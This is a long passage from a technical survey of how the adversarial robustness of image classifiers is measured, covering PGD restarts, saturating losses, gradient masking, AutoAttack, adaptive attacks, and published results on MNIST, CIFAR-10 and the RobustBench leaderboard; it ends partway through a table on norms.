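Croce and colleagues compared attacks using one start and 10,000 starts on an MNIST network. The network had been trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, but they measured its robustness under the ℓ2 norm. At a threshold of 3.0, the reported robust accuracy was 65.8% with one start and 6.4% with 10,000. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold of 1.0, the extra starts lowered it only from 35.2% to 33.2%. Mądry and colleagues had found that random starts almost always ended at nearly the same loss,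 but they used ℓ∞ perturbations on networks trained to resist them, so their result doesn't justify skipping restarts under another norm.

### Losses that stop giving directions

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. Let z_j be the network's score for label j, and p_j the probability computed from it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

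$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. This is why PGD failed on the very confident networks described earlier.

A network can be this certain without being robust. Suppose it gives the correct label a score of 10 and the only other label a score of 8, so the correct label has a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change its prediction on any image, but the gap grows from 2 to 200, and the probability of the wrong label drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

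*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that PGD was ineffective on one published CIFAR-10 defence because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more successful without changing the classifier's decisions.

One remedy is the Carlini-Wagner loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct score. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. But it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing by another difference between scores ("logits" is the usual name for these scores):

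$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here w is the highest score of any wrong label, z₍₁₎ is the highest score overall and z₍₃₎ is the third highest. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 5, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves the loss at −0.4. The loss is zero when the highest-scoring wrong label ties with the correct label, and positive when the wrong label scores higher.

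The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses can still misdirect the search, because at each round they raise the score of whichever wrong label currently scores highest. For an image of a cat, that label may be "dog", even if the threshold allows an adversarial example labelled "frog" but none labelled "dog". A targeted attack instead picks one wrong label and raises its score. Carlini and colleagues note that running a separate attack for each target sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack, even though causing any error is in theory easier than causing a particular one. Such a set of runs is also a bundle, since success with any target counts.

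For a target label t, the DLR loss becomes

$$\text{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The new denominator, in which z₍₄₎ is the fourth-highest score, prevents the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, if the correct label ranked first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign. The loss would then equal −1 at every nearby point, and its gradient would be zero.

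### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model's gradients become useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. Consider a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. But an allowed change of 8 can lower a value from 121 to 113, which lowers the rounded value from 128 to 112. The attacker can still change the network's input, in this case by 16 instead of 8, but PGD can't use a zero gradient to find which pixels to change.

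Training can also cause masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained on adversarial examples from the single-step attack FGSM may develop misleading gradients around each image instead of becoming robust. Its accuracy under FGSM can then be nearly perfect. They therefore advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

If the masking comes from a known step such as rounding, the attacker can get around it with BPDA, the substitution technique described earlier. Another option is a transfer attack, which avoids the masked gradients by generating adversarial examples on a different network and then trying them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence.

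Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. Some compare probabilities at nearby points to estimate which way to move, while others need only the final label and follow the boundary between two labels. Both can require over 100,000 runs of the classifier per image. A defence that hides its probabilities stops the first type, and Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that most gradient-free attacks worked poorly against randomised classifiers.

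The attack that Croce and colleagues developed uses the regions of image space on which a ReLU network is linear. Within one region, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a fairly easy optimisation problem. The attack starts from an image that the network assigns to another class, solves the problem in that region, and then samples a random point near the best solution so far to choose the next region. It checks up to 500 regions from each start. Since it uses neither a loss function nor gradient steps, it can't fail because the loss saturates or the step size is poorly chosen.

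On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the reported robust accuracy at an ℓ2 threshold of 2.0 was 64.4% under Carlini-Wagner, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 starts, and 3.2% under the linear-region attack. The network appears fairly robust under both gradient-based attacks only because those attacks share a weakness.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes many of these remedies. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune, and combines their results image by image.

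| Part | What it searches for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | any wrong label | 1 run of 100 rounds |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | each of 9 wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 rounds |
| FAB, targeted version | each of 9 wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 rounds |
| Square Attack | any wrong label, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε to explore the allowed set. In a run of 100 rounds, it reviews its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

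- fewer than 75% of the rounds since the last review raised the loss
- neither the step size nor the highest loss found so far has changed since the last review

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum to smooth out sudden turns. Each move combines three quarters of the newly computed move with one quarter of the previous one.

The review points depend on the total number of rounds, so a 200-round run explores with large steps for longer than a 100-round run and isn't a continuation of it. Its loss rises more slowly but usually ends higher.

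*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of rounds. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. The exceptions were mostly defences that masked their gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. These were the average robust accuracies for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often came out strongest:

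| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by four to six points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. DLR's main advantage over the Carlini-Wagner loss is reliability. On individual models, Carlini-Wagner was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

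Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage. They ran it with five random restarts on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and plain PGD gave a lower robust accuracy on five of them. Some of the gaps are suspiciously large. On one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% for APGD and 62.02% for PGD, whereas the AutoAttack paper reports 61.74% for APGD on the same model. Five restarts should make APGD stronger, so something probably went wrong with their APGD runs, but their PGD figures are still valid upper bounds.

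AutoAttack's other two parts are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, regardless of ε. It approximates the boundary between two labels by a flat surface, moves to that surface, and pulls the result back towards the original image. AutoAttack counts the perturbation as a success if its size is within ε. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three fail.

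Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet, so both targeted parts may miss an ImageNet adversarial example that the model assigns to one of the other labels.

Each part needs to attack only the images that the earlier parts failed to break, because further attacks can't change a combined score that is already 0. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the first part breaks 300 of them, the nine targeted APGD runs process only 600. The order of the parts affects the running time but not the final robust accuracy, as long as each part gives the same result on an image regardless of when it runs. It makes sense to run the faster attacks first, and APGD is the fastest of the four because each round needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

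The variety of attacks matters more than the number. Carlini and colleagues point out that the basic iterative method, another common attack, is nearly identical to PGD except for PGD's random start, so running both adds little. The AutoAttack paper proposes its set of attacks as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks, which researchers developed and tuned on existing defences, have a good chance of working poorly on a new one. They see very little value in testing against attackers who don't know the defence exists.

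The designer of an adaptive attack works out why standard attacks might fail on a particular defence, then changes the search to suit. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack succeeds only if the image gets past the detector with the wrong label. Standard PGD pushes the loss as high as possible without taking the detector into account, so it may distort the model's internal signals so much that the detector catches the image every time. An adaptive attack would add the detector's output to the loss and search for an image that is only just misclassified but that the detector accepts.

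In the rounding example, the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack would get no useful gradient from the defended model, and only Square Attack might succeed. Ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient is a one-line change that makes PGD useful again. Tailoring the gradients to the defence also helped in Lee and Kim's evaluation of diffusion purification, described earlier, where PGD gave a far lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

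An adaptive attack can be weaker than a standard one, because it is usually new code that nobody else has tested. Carlini and colleagues warn that it's easy to design an attack that never works on any model. They recommend trying the attack first on a model that is known to be weak or was deliberately built to be. They also suggest removing the defence's components and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, some ordinary part of the system is probably interfering with it. Bundling the adaptive attack with AutoAttack ensures that the measured robust accuracy is no higher than with AutoAttack alone.

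### When more computation doesn't help

More computation strengthens an attack only if the search reaches inputs it would not otherwise have tried. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with 10,000 and with 100,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, at an ℓ2 threshold of 1.0, the shorter run gave a robust accuracy of 22.6% and the longer one 22.8%. The gap is only one of the 500 test images, but at least one image that the shorter run broke must have survived the longer one.

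The same thing happened elsewhere in their main experiments, which covered nine networks at five thresholds each. Of these 45 comparisons, the extra iterations lowered robust accuracy in 12, made no difference in 28 and raised it in five. The largest drop was seven images, and no increase was more than two.

This probably happens because the longer attack can follow a different search path instead of continuing the shorter one. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a loss that measures how far the image is from being misclassified. It finds a good constant by trial and error, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. Extra iterations can turn an early failure into a success, after which the attack tries different constants and may end up with a larger perturbation.

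The slowest attack is also not always the strongest. For 500 images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the linear-region attack took 150 hours on one graphics processor, while Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 iterations took 55 hours. Yet Carlini-Wagner was slightly stronger on average across the three CIFAR-10 networks. On the MNIST network, extra iterations had barely helped Carlini-Wagner, so the linear-region attack's huge advantage there came from searching differently.

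PGD with a fixed step can waste most of its rounds in the loops described earlier. A typical loop has two points. Suppose the loss along one edge of the allowed set peaks between two points that are one step apart. The attack follows the gradient right from the left point and left from the right point, so it jumps back and forth over the peak.

Doldo and colleagues detect these loops by storing a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every perturbation. If a hash appears twice, the attack stops working on that image. Stopping there does not weaken the attack, because each PGD step depends only on the current perturbation, so a repeated perturbation leads to the same steps as before. This reasoning fails for classifiers that use fresh randomness and for attacks with momentum, such as APGD, where the next step also depends on the previous move.

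They tested the method on 12 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with a limit of 1,000 rounds per image. Robust accuracy was identical with and without loop detection on all 12. Loop detection saved between under 2% of the rounds, on two CIFAR-100 models, and over 96%, on one CIFAR-100 and one CIFAR-10 model. On four of the five ImageNet models, it saved about 90%. Where loops were rare, checking for them made the attack up to 2% slower.

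The saved rounds can be used for random restarts. Doldo and colleagues tested this on the seven CIFAR models, with a total limit of 500 rounds and a jump to a new random point whenever PGD entered a loop. Robust accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.34 points on five models. It rose by 0.01 and 0.03 points on the other two, where loops were rare and so few rounds were saved. The rise may have occurred because the version with restarts began at a random point while plain PGD began at the unmodified image. If so, neither attack tried all the points the other did.

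An attack can reach a higher average loss than another and still cause fewer misclassifications, so loss is not a reliable measure of an attack's strength. With ten labels, a model can classify an image correctly while giving the correct label a probability just above 10%, which means a cross-entropy loss of almost 2.3. It can also misclassify an image while giving the correct label a probability just below 50%, at a loss of only 0.7.

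Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined what else can be learned from the course of a PGD run. For each of three small networks, the study recorded 20 rounds of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

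Under attacks at a threshold of 0.1, the two robust networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the comparison is flawed because it uses robust accuracies at a threshold of 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

The results for gradient direction are more convincing. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients aligned, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Both figures come from attacks at a threshold of 0.1, where the networks were almost equally robust, so we can infer little from a steady gradient about how many images the network will misclassify.

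Durgule found that the round in which each image first broke separated the networks most clearly. This is partly true by definition, since robust accuracy counts only the images that never break. The timing also helps evaluators, because images still breaking in the final rounds suggest that the attack stopped too soon.

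## How far reported numbers have fallen under stronger attacks

Running different attacks on the same network shows how much its reported robust accuracy depends on the attack. One small network that classifies handwritten digits has an unusually long record of such tests. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack it in *MNIST Challenge*, and released its weights in October 2017. They had used adversarial training, generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. The training attack could change every pixel by up to an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

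### The MNIST network under the ℓ2 norm

Several groups then measured the network's robustness under the ℓ2 norm, often at a threshold of 1.5. This threshold allows an attacker to change nine pixels by 0.5 each, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. The network's training had not included changes that large to any single pixel.

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier MNIST network with ten kinds of ℓ2 attack. The attacks that follow gradients left between 88% and 96% of the images correctly classified. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original using only the network's final label, left 37%. The next lowest result from a single attack was 71%. Taking the best attack for each image gave 35%. According to Schott and colleagues, the original paper on the training method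 reported that the median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network was more than 5. With the Boundary Attack, the median was 1.4.

A year later, Croce and colleagues reached 25.8% with their linear-region attack. Clean accuracy was 98.8% in one evaluation and 98.4% in the other, so the two used different images. Every number in the following table comes from the first 500 MNIST test images, so the numbers are comparable. The FAB results are from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), and the rest are from Croce and colleagues. DeepFool is an older, very fast attack that stops at the first error it finds.

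| Attack on the same network | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 threshold 1.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| PGD, 1 start | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| FAB, 1 start | 47.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear-region attack | 25.8% | 3.2% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 12.2% | 0.2% |

At the threshold of 1.5, 443 of the 500 images were still classified correctly after PGD with one start, and 61 after FAB with 100 starts. So at least 382 of the 443 images that looked robust under PGD had an adversarial example within that threshold.

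### How the linear-region attack finds them

The linear-region attack, as described earlier, looks for the smallest perturbation in one linear region of the network at a time. Inside one region, which we can call Q, the score for label j is w_j · x + b_j for some fixed list of numbers w_j and constant b_j. The smallest perturbation that makes a wrong label l score at least as high as the correct label y is then the solution of

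$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_l-w_y)\cdot(x+\delta) + b_l-b_y \ge 0,\quad x+\delta \in Q$$

with the added condition that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Linear inequalities also describe the borders of Q, one for each ReLU, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard methods solve reliably. There are far too many regions to solve it in all of them, so the attack picks a sample:

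1. Take the five wrong labels that the network scores highest on the original image. For each one, find the closest training image that the network correctly gives that label.
2. On the straight line between this training image and the original, use repeated halving to find a misclassified point close to the original.
3. Pick a random point near the best misclassified image found so far, favouring the side that faces the original.
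4. Identify the region that contains this point. If the attack has already checked the region, skip it. Otherwise, solve the quadratic program there, and stop early if it becomes clear that the region can't improve on the current best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 500 times from each of the five starting points, and keep the smallest perturbation.

The search works because the boundary between two labels continues from one region into the next. Near a point on the boundary there are usually others, some closer to the original image, and the attack moves through these towards the image.

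One run also gives the robust accuracy at every threshold, because it records the smallest perturbation found for each image. The robust accuracy at a given threshold is the fraction of images whose recorded perturbation is larger than that threshold. PGD needs a separate run for each threshold.

### Why following the gradient failed

Schott and colleagues also ran versions of three gradient attacks that estimated the gradient by comparing the network's outputs at nearby images. These left 88% to 90% of the images correctly classified. PGD's poor results therefore seem to come from gradients being a poor guide on this network, rather than from a programming error in the gradient calculation, which would be the simplest explanation.

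One possible reason is that most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white. A network can therefore gain a lot of ℓ∞ robustness by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, because a change of 0.3 can't push a value of 0 or 1 past the midpoint. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on rounded images, and it kept 64% accuracy under all their ℓ∞ attacks at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without rounding. If the MNIST network learned to do something similar through adversarial training, its scores would barely change when a pixel changed slightly, but would change sharply near the midpoint. The gradient at the original image would then be a poor guide to which nine pixels to push halfway.

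Croce and Hein also blame gradient masking. They argue that FAB avoids the problem because it uses the direction of a gradient and not its size. FAB estimates the ℓ2 distance from the current image to the boundary between the correct label y and a wrong label l as

$$d = \frac{\lvert z_l - z_y\rvert}{\lVert \nabla z_l - \nabla z_y\rVert_2}$$

where z_l and z_y are the scores of the two labels. Like the DLR loss, this distance stays the same if all the scores grow by the same factor.

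This can't fully explain the result for the MNIST network, because the version of PGD in the same experiments also ignored the gradient's size, rescaling every gradient to a fixed length before each step. Another difference is that PGD never leaves the allowed set, while the Boundary Attack, the linear-region attack and FAB can find an error farther away and then work back towards the original image. But the Carlini-Wagner attack can also search outside the allowed set, and it left robust accuracy at 77.6%. Nobody seems to have established which difference matters most.

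Even FAB depended heavily on the number of random starts. At the 1.5 threshold, robust accuracy was 47.0% with one start, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with 100, which suggests that more starts would have lowered it further.

The MNIST network is an extreme case. Croce and Hein compared ℓ2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five thresholds each, and measured how far the robust accuracy under each attack was above the lowest found. Leaving out this one MNIST network reduced the average gap from 9.65 to 1.44 points for Carlini-Wagner and from 9.51 to 3.54 points for PGD with 100 starts.

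Croce and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem on another MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. At an ℓ2 threshold of 2.0, robust accuracy was 27.0% under PGD with 10,000 starts and 4.8% under the linear-region attack. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 perturbations, however, PGD was slightly stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 67.2%, compared with 68.0% for the linear-region attack. On three networks for classifying traffic signs, the linear-region attack never beat the best competing attack by more than 4.2 points.

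### The same network under the ℓ∞ norm

Stronger attacks barely changed the reported accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, which the training had targeted. Madry and colleagues asked each entrant to submit a perturbed version of all 10,000 MNIST test images. They checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3, ran the network on the images and published the accuracy, which is therefore a valid upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

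| Date | Attack by someone who has the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM, a single step | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 1 run of 100 rounds | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| February 2019 | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
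| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The best attack in the earlier round, when the weights were still secret, had lowered accuracy to 92.76%. PGD with 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62% as soon as the organisers opened a leaderboard for attackers with the weights. Over almost four more years, other attacks lowered it by another 1.62 points, or 162 images, with only six of those images coming in the last two and a half years. The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

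AutoAttack does slightly worse than the best entries on the challenge leaderboard. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model and lists the 50-restart result of 89.62% as the original claim. Eight leaderboard entries reduce accuracy below 88.50%.

Many attacks on the ℓ∞ leaderboard end up near 88%, but the true robust accuracy could still be much lower, as it was in the ℓ2 results. At the threshold of 1.5, Carlini-Wagner and PGD with 10,000 starts agreed to within three points, at 77.6% and 74.8%, when the true figure on those images was at most 12.2%. Agreement between attacks is better evidence when they search in different ways, and the ℓ∞ leaderboard has some variety, including the gradient-free Square Attack, which left 88.25%.

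### AutoAttack on 49 published models

Results for one network are weak evidence of how often published numbers are too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* ran AutoAttack, with the same settings every time, on models from 35 papers at recent machine learning and computer vision conferences. It used the original models where they were available and otherwise retrained them with the original code. The evaluation covered 49 models that always give the same answer for the same image, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2 robustness.

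AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original evaluation gave 52.81%. That evaluation used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain a small share of the differences.

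The differences fall into two fairly distinct groups. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255, nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points, and fourteen lost between 2.4 and 5.8. Of the remaining two, one lost 0.27 points and the other was the exception. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training, and their published numbers were usually only a few points too high.

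The individual results of the four attacks help explain the difference. The table below compares two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with two models whose robustness mostly disappeared. One of the latter two uses the Max-Mahalanobis loss, which trains the network to place its output near a fixed target point for each label. The other uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The threshold is 8/255 for the first three rows and 0.031, almost the same, for the last.

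| CIFAR-10 model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
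| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the two adversarially trained models, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within about two points of each other, and Square Attack is weaker because it has less information. On the other two models, the results vary widely. FAB didn't lower the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy at all from its clean value of 79.28%, and Square Attack was stronger than all three gradient-based attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients should normally be weaker than one that does, so this is a warning sign of gradient masking.

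Square Attack being the strongest of the four attacks isn't a conclusive sign, because it was also the strongest on almost every MNIST model, including several whose robust accuracy fell by only one to three points.

The robust accuracy measured for the Max-Mahalanobis model depended strongly on details unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein ran PGD on it with the cross-entropy loss and got 90.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB, which needed neither adjustment, lowered it to 0.3%. The defence's designers had known that cross-entropy worked badly on their model, so they had attacked it with their own loss and got 31.4%. This was a much better estimate than 90.2%, but still at least 31 percentage points too high.

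A CIFAR-10 model that Wang and Zhang published in 2019 fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, so unlike the models that fell to near zero, it kept some real resistance to these attacks. Its published robust accuracy was almost 20 points higher than that of the standard adversarially trained model in the first row of the table, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points lower, so anyone choosing between the two training methods from the published numbers would have chosen the worse one.

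The paper also reports tests of defences that add randomness, with the gradient averaged over 20 runs and the results scored over five. In all nine comparisons, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The largest gap was for a version of an energy-based classifier, whose robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92% at a threshold of 8/255.

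### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

A reported number can be unreliable even when researchers have tested the defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and reported results for every one they chose. Nearly all the original papers had tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve of them confirmed the results.

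They read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and built the simplest attack that would test the guess. They used only existing techniques. The table lists results where their summary gives accuracy before and after. Thresholds vary between rows, so the defences aren't comparable.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
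| Networks voting by an error-correcting code | 57% | 5% |
| Networks trained to disagree with each other | 48% | 0% |
| Averaging over mixtures with other images, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with a detector for each label | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors alone used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Breaking the third defence took almost no new ideas. The defence combines several networks trained to make different mistakes, on the theory that one perturbation will rarely fool them all. The original evaluation used several attacks, but all were close variants of PGD and ran for ten rounds with a step of one tenth of the threshold, barely enough to reach the edge of the allowed set. Tripling the step lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 rounds lowered it to 10%, and trying each image three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which works along the boundary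 between labels, fooled the defence on the remaining images.

In the k-winners-take-all defence, a tiny change to the image can alter which signals are among the k largest, so the network's output jumps around and its gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, and before each step they estimated a smoothed gradient by comparing the output at 20,000 slightly different versions of the image. This attack left a robust accuracy of 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had left 18.50% on a model of this type.

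The defence with a detector for each label first classifies the image, then runs only the detector for the predicted label, and rejects the image if that detector flags it. The original adaptive attack's objective was to fool the classifier and every detector at once, which is much harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong label at a time and tried to fool only the classifier and that label's detector. This lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

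An attack can also use the wrong loss, in which case even a perfect search would fail and more rounds or restarts won't help. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always produces a stronger attack, and they found that several original evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

Some defences fell only to about the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. The defence that averages over mixtures of images fell from 57% to 43.9%, and its underlying adversarially trained network had 42.5% on its own. Almost all the apparent benefit of the averaging came from the weakness of the original attack. The detectors used as a classifier ended slightly below standard adversarial training.

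Combining a defence with adversarial training can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. With adversarial training added, its designers reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 26.3%, well below the 44.04% of the standard adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak to find good adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

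Independent evaluations can also nearly agree, as they did for ME-Net without adversarial training. Its designers reported 40.8% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.2% on 1,000 images and the adaptive attack reduced to 15%. Removing the deletion step didn't make the attack any stronger, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the trained network was somewhat robust.

They warn that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack covered four of the same defences, and on two it succeeded only partly, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely. It can't run on many of the others, such as defences that reject suspicious images.

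### Small corrections at the top of the leaderboard

Large drops in reported robust accuracy have become less likely for models already tested with AutoAttack, but smaller drops still occur. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached.

In April 2026, RobustBench listed the leading CIFAR-10 model, which comes from the scaling study described earlier, at 73.71% both under AutoAttack and under the strongest attack on record. This means no attack recorded on the leaderboard had improved on AutoAttack for this model since 2024. RobustBench listed the leading CIFAR-100 model at 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under a newer attack called MALT, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000.

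Both leading models used adversarial training with millions of synthetic images. MeanSparse, in second place on both lists, is an operation that researchers add to such a model after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals. Results from an attack that used BPDA to bypass this operation contradicted AutoAttack results suggesting that MeanSparse made both models more robust.

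| | CIFAR-10 model | Same model with MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 model | Same model with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| Lowest known | 73.71% | 73.10% | 42.66% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add 1.57 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. With the lowest known values, it lowers robust accuracy by 0.61 and 0.41 points. These corrections of two or three points are much smaller than the large drops of 2020, but they exceed the improvement MeanSparse was supposed to provide. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence for any defence that adds a new operation to an existing model, until someone has attacked that operation directly.

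## How the bound depends on the norm and the threshold

The leaderboard figures above all use one norm and one threshold, ℓ∞ at 8/255. Changing either changes the bound for the same model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 30 published robust models under three norms, each at its customary threshold. The CIFAR-10 model they label C6, which was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had a robust accuracy of 66.5% under ℓ∞ at 8/255, 64.2% under ℓ2 and 9.1% under ℓ1. All three figures are valid upper bounds, but on different quantities, so a robust accuracy for C6 is incomplete without its norm and threshold.

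### What each norm allows

A CIFAR-10 image consists of d = 3,072 colour values, which evaluators usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. If the perturbation changes these values by δ₁, …, δ_d, its size under the four common norms is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\sum_j|\delta_j|,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_0=\#\{j:\delta_j\neq 0\}$$

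The norms differ in how far an attacker can concentrate the change. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, all the values share one limit, so leaving one pixel alone lets the attacker change another one more. ℓ∞ limits each value separately, so the attacker can't make that trade. The table uses the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds and gives changes in steps of 1/255.

| Threshold | Largest change to a single value | Change to each value if the attacker changes all 3,072 equally |
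|---|---|---|
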